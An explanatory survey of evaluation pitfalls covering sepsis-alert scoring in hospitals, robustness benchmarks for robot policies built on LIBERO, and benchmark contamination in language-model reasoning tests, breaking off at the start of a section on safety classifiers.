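Most of these figures come from patient-level scoring, which reduces each hospital stay to its highest relevant score, even though version 2 makes 96 predictions a day for every patient. Suppose a patient triggers an alert every day for ten days and develops sepsis on the tenth. An evaluator who uses only the highest score from the eight hours before onset counts one correct alert and ignores the nine earlier false alarms. Prediction-level scoring counts all ten alerts, because each prediction is scored by whether sepsis begins within a set period afterwards.

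Tuttle and colleagues used both methods on the same patients. For the prediction-level analysis, they took each patient's highest score over the past two hours, at every hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and positive predictive value from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one. Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis.

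Other studies found a smaller drop. The four-system study measured a prediction-level AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.84 with an 8-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without localisation, which may have lowered its score. They also calculated AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Pooling the hours would probably have produced a higher figure, because 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, when alerts were also more common.

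The more informative method depends on how a hospital uses the scores. If the scores trigger pop-ups that interrupt staff, the prediction-level figures are closer to what staff experience. In the four-system study, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours led to far fewer alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. If a hospital instead used the scores to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, staff would have to respond to only 4 to 8 alerts to catch one case.

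### Which patients count as having sepsis

No single test can establish that a patient has sepsis, so evaluators use definitions that a computer can apply to patient records. Dutta and colleagues compared three of these definitions on the same 198,494 hospital visits, using a version 2 model that Mass General Brigham had trained on its own patients. In the table, average precision is the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

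| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training version 2 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were correct most often under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many cases meet that definition. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report different results for the same model without either making a mistake. Singh's study used a definition based on SEP-1, so its AUROC of 0.63 is not directly comparable with results for Sepsis-3.

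AUROC also depends on which patients without sepsis are included. In this study, the emergency department sent the patient home in about 68% of visits, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. Such patients are easy to tell from the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

This may explain some of the differences between the four health systems. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where AUROC was highest, but roughly a day at Michigan and OHSU. Michigan and OHSU also treat more complex cases, in which other serious illnesses can resemble sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study that tested version 1 at nine hospitals and found that it performed worse where sepsis, cancer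 and multiple health conditions were more common.

### What local validation can and cannot catch

In a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools, the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, and the researchers called for local validation. An Epic spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. The spokesperson added that the current sepsis model has built-in localisation and that Epic already advises customers to validate models locally. The four-system results support the point about first-generation models, since version 2 had a much higher AUROC. But false alarms remain a problem, and the reply offers little to hospitals still using version 1.

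Before launch, a hospital can run the model silently, recording the scores without showing them to staff, as Mass General Brigham did for more than five months. A silent run can reveal poor ranking, an unsuitable threshold or more alerts than staff can handle before any of these affects care. The hospital can also check whether the alerts come before doctors act. At Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3 AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, so the result depends on which order they treat as the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

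Small hospitals may not have enough sepsis cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. The two smallest hospitals in that study together recorded 102 cases. If a model flags 60% of 102 cases, the margin of error is about 10 points, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Hospitals also cannot use a silent run to predict later changes in patients or in how staff work. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals jumped when COVID-19 arrived, even though patient numbers had fallen. A hospital that counts its alerts would notice such a jump quickly, but it would need patients' outcomes to tell whether the model had become less accurate. Dutta and colleagues compared scores with outcomes every week and found no decline during their study.

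Once staff can see the alerts, however, the alerts can change the labels. Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction plus a suspected infection, which evaluators infer from an order for cultures and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the false alarm as a success. Early treatment can also prevent organ dysfunction, so that a useful alert counts as false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 replaced version 1, which is reassuring, but the two effects could partly cancel out.

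Evaluations before and after launch both miss patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, so an alert for one of these patients counts as a false alarm, even though they are the patients an alert could help most. Doctors would have to review a sample of untreated patients' records to find them.

Accuracy also does not establish that alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Cull and others in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert's introduction. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate by itself. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and others that found no improvement in how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics. Hospitals could test the effect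 of alerts more reliably by showing them for some patients and hiding them for others, but those that already rely on a model may be reluctant to switch it off. For that reason, Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side.

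## Robot policies tested with moved objects and changed instructions

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. A simulator can repeat a task with only one detail changed, such as the camera's position or the wording of the instruction. Researchers have done this with LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which many policies succeed more than 95% of the time. When the objects started in new places, the success rate of some of these policies fell from 98% to zero.

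### Test scenes that match the training scenes

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm by hand. A run succeeds once all of the task's listed conditions, such as "the bowl is on the plate", are true. Liu and colleagues wanted to study robots that learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Most later work uses only 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where a bowl is, the Object suite varies which object to pick up, the Goal suite varies what to do in an unchanging scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps.

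In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual LIBERO test repeats the training tasks. The instruction, scenery, objects and success rule are the same, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to notice. The test is therefore effectively not held out, and a policy could succeed on it by replaying a memorised movement.

### Changing one thing at a time

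LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, both released in October 2025, change one part of a task and keep the rest the same. If success falls by more than chance would explain, the change must be the cause. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change and generated 2,000 altered scenes for each kind. The table gives success rates for three of the policies.

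| Change | What it involves | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera | New distance, position or tilt | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose | The arm's joints start at other angles | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording | Longer or less direct instructions | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | New colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
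| Background | New textures on walls, table or floor | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image quality | Blur, fog or distortion | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Separate tests of camera and background changes show that the camera is clearly the main cause of UniVLA's collapse. Changing both together would have left two possible causes. Testing one change at a time can also locate a cause within the policy. OpenVLA-OFT receives images from an external camera and a wrist camera. A version trained without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of runs when the external camera moved, but did just as well as the full version with new backgrounds. The wrist camera therefore probably helps OpenVLA-OFT cope with a moved external camera.

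Among the layout changes, adding objects made little difference to several policies, but moving the target caused large drops in success. The drops were even larger in LIBERO-PRO, which ran each task 50 times. The project's webpage, *LIBERO PRO*, reports that on the Goal suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 98% of the original runs, 96% with the objects' appearance changed and 0% with their positions changed. The newer π0.5 fell from 97% to 38% when the objects were moved. The 38% is an average across ten tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of runs on four of them and in none on the other six.

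Scores are comparable only within one benchmark. OpenVLA's original score is 98% on LIBERO-PRO's Goal suite but 76.5% in LIBERO-Plus. The gap is so large that the two projects probably tested differently trained versions of the model.

Testing on identical scenes also makes it easier to compare policies. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran each policy once on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. On the tasks with a moved camera, one new policy solved 71 that its baseline failed, while the baseline solved 9 that the new policy failed. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

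Testing one change at a time can miss problems that arise only when changes are combined. Suppose one change leaves a policy with 60% of its usual successes and another leaves it with 80%. If the changes act independently, the two together should leave it with 48% (0.6 × 0.8). Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each pair of changes and found that it consistently succeeded less often than this calculation predicts.

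### Whether a policy uses its instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 16 points. Either the policy works well with new wording, or the instruction has little effect on what it does. Fei and colleagues ran two more tests to determine which explanation was right.

| New instruction | If the policy uses it | If the policy ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in other words | The robot does the task as before | The robot does the task as before |
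| Blank or meaningless text | The robot often fails | The robot does the task as before |
| A request for another object in the scene | The robot reaches for the new object | The robot reaches for the old object |

With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it did with the original instruction. When Fei and colleagues named a different object in the instruction and changed the success rule to match, its success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the robot went for the original object rather than reaching for the new one and missing, which suggests that the policy ignored the instruction. In one run, the instruction named butter, but the robot picked up alphabet soup.

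Zhou and colleagues show similar cases but do not count them. A robot given the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd" still fetched the salad dressing, and when they removed the bottle, it reached for where the bottle had been. When they changed the task, OpenVLA and π0 failed every run on all 40 tasks, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 4% of runs on any task. A likely reason is that if each training scene comes with only one instruction, the policy can identify the task from the images and learn it without using the words.

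Language affects at least some of these policies, so the claim that they ignore it altogether is too strong. The original OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8% in LIBERO-Plus when the wording changed. Fei and colleagues also report that blank instructions caused a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT, but only on the Long suite. This is puzzling because tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so the images alone should not show which task to do. The evidence on rewording is also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues write that policies are severely sensitive to paraphrases, but the scores on their webpage barely change when the instruction is paraphrased.

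### Changes during a run

A robot may also have to deal with a cup that somebody moves while it is reaching for it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies with 22 changes made before a run and 20 made during it. During a run, the simulator may:

- move the target or its destination, or put an obstacle in the way
- shake the camera or change the lighting
- freeze or delay the images
- repeat an old command or briefly take over the arm
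- hold the gripper open on the first attempt, or put a carried object back on the table as if the robot had dropped it
- restate the instruction in other words.

The tests use eight tasks, two from each suite. The paper does not state the number of runs, but most scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 30 runs per task. If so, a score for one change in one suite has a margin of error of up to 13 points. The table shows averages over many changes, which are more precise for these eight tasks.

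| Policy | Original | Changed before the run | Changed during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

FastWAM beats π0.5 on the original tasks but does worse after both kinds of change. LingBot-VA has the highest average for changes during a run, but when an object was dropped, it succeeded in at most 1.7% of runs in any suite, compared with 28% to 95% for π0.5, depending on the suite. Someone choosing by the average alone would pick LingBot-VA even for a job in which objects often slip.

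Another experiment tested whether policies use new images. In some runs, the simulator froze the camera images just before the change, for about an eighth of the length of a normal run. After the target moved, π0.5 succeeded in 50.4% of runs with live images and 41.3% with frozen ones, so new images helped somewhat. But when an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9.0% of runs with live images and 50.0% with frozen ones. Perhaps the unfamiliar object in the images disrupted the policy more than the physical obstruction did.

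### Whether the altered tests are fair and realistic

A low score is not evidence about a policy if the change has made the task impossible. All three benchmarks keep the original goal and success rule, except in tests that deliberately change the task. When Fei and colleagues move a bowl described as "next to the cookie box", it stays next to the box. LIBERO-Pro2.0 requires every object to remain within reach and every obstacle to leave another route open. All 1,648 of its altered tasks were also checked in six rounds, through a review of almost 20,000 recorded runs.

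The best proof that a task is possible is a policy that can do it. In one LIBERO-Pro2.0 test on the Object suite, something blocks the basket just before the robot can put an object in. Sixteen policies failed every run, but LingBot-VA succeeded in every run. In LIBERO-Plus, none of the original ten policies did much better than 50% with a new starting pose, but *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that reaches 96.2%, so nearly all of those tasks must be possible.

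Some of LIBERO-Pro2.0's combined changes look less fair. One combination alters both an object's colour and how tightly it fits its container. Five policies each succeeded in at least 69% of runs with either change alone, but in only 9% to 13% with both. Scores would fall to about that level if one of the eight tasks remained easy and the other seven had become impossible. The paper's review covered only tasks with a single change, so an error in the combined tasks could have gone unnoticed.

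Fei and colleagues also removed altered tasks that most policies could solve, leaving 10,030 tasks, so an overall LIBERO-Plus score does not estimate success under typical changes. Removing those tasks shifted OpenVLA-OFT's score by no more than about five points for any kind of change.

Some of the changes are larger than many users need to worry about. LIBERO-Plus can move the camera to twice its original distance or far around the scene, which matters little in a factory where the camera is bolted in place. Small differences from the object positions used in training are much harder to prevent. Zhou and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units on the simulator's scale.

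Simulation also omits some of the difficulties of handling real objects. LIBERO-Pro2.0 does not vary weight or friction, and it places a "dropped" object in its new position without simulating the fall. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Pro2.0 tested policies only in simulation, so their scores cannot show how well they predict success on physical robots. Testing this would require running the same policies in both settings and comparing the rankings. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* mentions RoboDojo, a 2026 benchmark that combines simulated and real-world tests. The kinds of failure may carry over better than the percentages, because there is no obvious reason to expect a policy that reaches for an object's old position in a simulator to do better on a real table.

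### Training on the altered scenes

Newer policies score much higher on LIBERO-Plus than OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 69.6% overall in 2025. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8%, about two points more than π0.5, and 98.2% on the original tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0, which was not trained on altered scenes, succeeded in 96.75% of 2,000 original runs and 80.03% of 10,030 altered ones.

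Developers can also train policies on altered scenes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in such scenes, and its overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, the score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the camera angles in training were only 5° away from those in the test. With a changed starting pose for the robot, which the training data did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. For a policy trained this way, much of LIBERO-Plus is close to an ordinary held-out test. Other teams can easily train policies in a similar way, since RLinf's *RL with LIBERO-Pro & LIBERO-Plus Benchmark* is a guide to training on both altered benchmarks.

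In an independent test on LIBERO-Pro2.0, the benefit of the extra training disappears. The policy scored 59.2% with the extra training and 59.3% without it when changes were made before the run, and 63.8% and 64.3% when they were made during the run. When the camera position changed, the policy with the extra training succeeded in only about 10% of runs. The camera changes in the two benchmarks may differ, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, while LIBERO-Pro2.0 can also change how the cameras line up with each other.

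Training a robot policy on one kind of change can help it handle that change in tasks where it hasn't practised it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes a version of π0.5 trained on 800 demonstrations with five kinds of change and 800 without any. On altered versions of the eight test tasks, its average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The average gain on the other four kinds of change was about nine points. The training data also included unaltered demonstrations of the eight test tasks, so the policy had practised both the tasks and the kinds of change, but not together. A tester would have to keep at least one kind of change out of training and report its score separately to find out how such a policy handles an unfamiliar change.

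## Language-model reasoning tests rebuilt with new and altered problems

A language model can get a maths problem right because the problem and its solution were in its training data. Most reasoning tests are public, and developers train models on text from the internet, so copies of the test problems easily get in. To find out how much this affects scores, researchers have written new problems and altered old ones, then compared models' scores on these with their scores on the original tests.

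### How contamination raises a score

Contamination includes near copies of test items in the training data as well as exact ones. Suppose a model can solve 70% of unfamiliar problems and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. In general, if c is the share of the test that the model has memorised and p is the share of unfamiliar problems it can solve,

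score = c + (1 − c) × p,

so contamination adds c × (1 − p). A correct answer from memory counts the same as one the model worked out, so the score of 76% looks like evidence of generalisation. Hoeffding's inequality offers no protection, because it applies only if the test examples played no part in producing the model.

Developers often delete training documents that share long runs of words with a known test, but this can miss paraphrases and translations. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly and have to infer it from how the model behaves on other problems.

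### One problem in five versions

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school maths problems, including a test set of 1,319. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The table shows invented examples of four ways to rebuild this problem.

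| Version | Example | Correct answer | Telltale wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As above | 14 | |
| New problem, similar difficulty | A baker makes 40 rolls, sells 12 and then 9, and gives away 6. How many are left? | 13 | |
| New numbers | 64 blocks, 27 animals, 35 rings and 213 toys in total | 87 | 14 |
| Irrelevant fact | Five of the stuffed animals are smaller than average | 14 | 19, from leaving out the five small animals |
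| Changed premise | Each stuffed animal counts as two toys | 6 | 14 |

Adding only an irrelevant fact would not catch a model that had memorised the answer, because the answer is still 14. Testers can also change the numbers.

### New problems of matched difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps. A second person solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They then removed some problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

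The new GSM1k problems seem about as hard as those in GSM8K, which matters because harder problems could by themselves explain lower scores. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K did not yet exist, also did about equally well on both sets, but they were too weak at maths for this to be a sensitive check.

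In tests from April to July 2024, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8k. Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. For a model that solves half the problems, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points in either direction, so chance alone does not explain the largest gaps. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have done from memory alone. The strongest models had little or no gap.

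If the new problems are as difficult as the old ones, a clear gap shows that the old score overstates how well the model handles similar new problems, but not that test items leaked. Zhang, Da and colleagues looked for leaks by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap, so leaks probably contributed. But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which had one of the largest gaps, assigned the test text a relatively low probability. Its training rewarded individual solution steps, and those rewards may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the problems themselves. Developers can also widen the gap by training on imitations of the test or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

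The absence of a gap proves less about contamination. Llemma, a maths model with public training data, had almost no gap even though its developers found a few GSM8K problems in that data. By the formula above, if a model solves 97% of unfamiliar problems, memorising the entire test would add only 3 points. The small gaps of the strongest models in 2024 are therefore compatible with both clean and heavily contaminated training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards thinking that these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have kept the test out of that model's data alone.

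Like any uncontaminated held-out test, GSM1k and similar sets measure only performance on problems from the same kind of source as the original benchmark. A model could score as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K and still fail when a problem contains an irrelevant fact or an unusual rule.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variables in place of names and numbers. Each template also has conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on all 5,000. For another test, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

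| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot truly reason and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The second column of scores only weakly supports this. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that 100 original problems are too few to measure small drops. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes its score on the new versions. Testing each model separately, they found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new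 versions, and one did significantly better.

The new versions also contain larger numbers. In the toy problem, the template requires a total of 100 to 500 and an answer of 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original total of 62 or answer of 14. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers like the originals and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, although the estimate comes from a single template.

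In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a problem should get it right whatever names it uses, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a separate toss of a biased coin. Their objection has some merit because the versions of a problem are closely related, and comparing them with each other is the most informative test.

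Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, made that comparison for 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, using a statistical method that lets difficulty vary by template. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models, compared with about one expected by chance. Once they accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so the drop probably came from calculation errors. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training. A few small models therefore probably depended on familiar problems, but the results do not support a general claim about language models.

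The results for English may not hold in other languages. MGSM-Pro, whose abstract appears on Mila's page *Kosei Uemura*, applies the same approach to nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many of the languages with little training text.

### Irrelevant facts and ambiguous questions

The drops on GSM-NoOp were large, and Ivanova and colleagues found them statistically significant for all 25 models. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. o1-mini wrongly subtracted those five from the total.

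*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements meant to be irrelevant. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each statement was irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. One rejected statement reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could change the total score. On the 117 approved problems, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

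A likely explanation for this recovery is that many "wrong" answers were reasonable responses to unclear questions. Better models cannot explain it, because GPT-4o had also taken the 2024 test. However, the filter may also have removed some of the best test problems, since a statement that misleads one language model may look ambiguous to another. When Claude Opus 4.6 served as a second checker, it approved about three times as many statements, and the drops were still not significant. People would need to check Apple's original problems to learn how many of the 2024 failures were real mistakes.

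### Stable averages and unstable answers

Meaningless text avoids the question of whether an added fact might matter. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 21,000 characters of random letter strings before each question in four benchmarks. They collected 20 answers to each question without the added text and 20 with it, using ten different texts. For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the text minus its accuracy without it. Then

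average change = the mean of Δᵢ, and

instability = the mean of |Δᵢ|.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on one question and rises from 40% to 90% on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 50 points. Random variation between answers creates some instability even when the added text has no effect, so the researchers estimated this amount from the answers without added text and subtracted it.

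The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The last column is the average loss on the 10% of questions that worsened most. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
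| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average accuracy hardly changed, because gains on other questions offset a drop of about 16 points on the worst tenth. Accuracy changed on different questions for different models, with an average correlation of zero between models, so testers cannot compile one list of fragile questions for all of them. A model's accuracy was somewhat more likely to change on questions it already answered inconsistently, but this inconsistency did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

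Reasoning before answering reduces the problem. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4, but even at a high reasoning setting it did much worse on some questions with the added text. Testers can measure these effects by collecting repeated answers to each question, but not from average accuracy alone.

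### Problems far from the training set

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it generate answers and rewarding the correct ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters). It first compared training on a benchmark's official training problems with training directly on its test problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7B model scored 74.0% either way, up from 68.8% before training. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% after training on the training problems and 91.9% after training on the test problems.

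One argument is that a test is no longer informative if training on it gives no advantage. But we would also expect equal scores if the model had learned a skill that transferred fully to similar problems. In either case, the scores can't be used to detect contamination, because a model that trained on the test scores the same as one that didn't.

To test the models on less similar problems, Chen and colleagues used a network that turns each problem's text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They sorted 44,785 problems into three clusters and trained each model on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster. They then ranked the remaining problems by their distance from the centre of the training set, using

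distance between a and b = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. They divided the ranking into five equal groups and tested the models on 80 problems from each. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost through training.

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
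| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Training helped on near problems and seemed to hurt on the farthest ones, but the losses are uncertain. They amount to only two or three problems out of 80, at 1.25 points each. If the trained and untrained models disagreed on a tenth of the problems, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The steady decline from near to far is better evidence than the losses. It appears in both models, but they shared training and test problems, so they do not confirm it independently. The groups of problems may also differ in difficulty or subject, which could account for part of the decline.

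Distance between texts is also only a rough guide to whether a problem needs different reasoning. Changing the toy problem so that each stuffed animal counts as two toys barely alters the text, so this method would place the new version very close to the original. But a model that had memorised the original would get the new version wrong.

### Premises that contradict memory

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of change separately by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems so that each stated a false rule and required the model being tested to use it. For example, the number of divisors of 12 is normally (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6, because 12 = 2² × 3¹. One rewritten problem told the model to add the two bracketed sums, which gives 5, but the model multiplied them and answered 6.

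After reinforcement learning on MATH, the 3B model scored 64.2% on ordinary problems and 36.0% on the rewritten ones, and the 7B model scored 74.8% and 41.2%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 5% unsolvable and 7% ambiguous, too few to explain drops of around 30 points. Some of the problems were still confusing. For example, one defines average speed as time divided by distance but requires an answer in kilometres per hour.

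Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning. Their examples fit this explanation, but a model could also fail because an unfamiliar rule makes the calculation harder. Reporting how many of the wrong answers were remembered ones would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not include this count. The robot tests made a similar distinction by recording whether the arm reached for the old object. The paper also gives no scores on the rewritten problems for the models before reinforcement learning, so the results do not show that this training caused the weakness.

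### Keeping test problems new

Any of these tests can become contaminated once its problems are public. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three open models with different origins reached 95% on it. Even a private test can leak, because testing a proprietary model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, so the team kept a few extra problems in reserve. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in its questions.

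A template can generate new numbers for every test, but the same method solves every problem it produces. A model that has learned the method from one version can solve the rest, so new numbers only prevent models from relying on memorised answers.

Other tests, such as LiveCodeBench for programming, record when each problem first appeared so that evaluators can use only problems newer than the model's training data. This makes leaks less likely, but a new problem may still closely resemble an old one. A drop in scores on problems published after the training cut-off can be a sign of contamination, but the newer problems may also be harder. The evidence for contamination is stronger if models with later cut-offs do not show the drop on the same problems.

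In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, which it had published in August 2024. The benchmark tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* adds that SWE-bench Verified also had basic design faults.

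SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models became much better at programming in that time, but the public tasks may also have entered their training data, and the rise alone doesn't establish how much each contributed. The benchmark also includes tasks from private software. If these are equally difficult, a smaller rise on them would suggest that contamination or training aimed at the public tasks inflated the public scores.

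## Safety classifiers tested on data sources they were not trained on

Companies that offer language models to the public often run a separate classifier to flag harmful requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Some of these classifiers have an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out tests, but they do much worse on prompts from datasets they were not trained on.

### How an activation probe works

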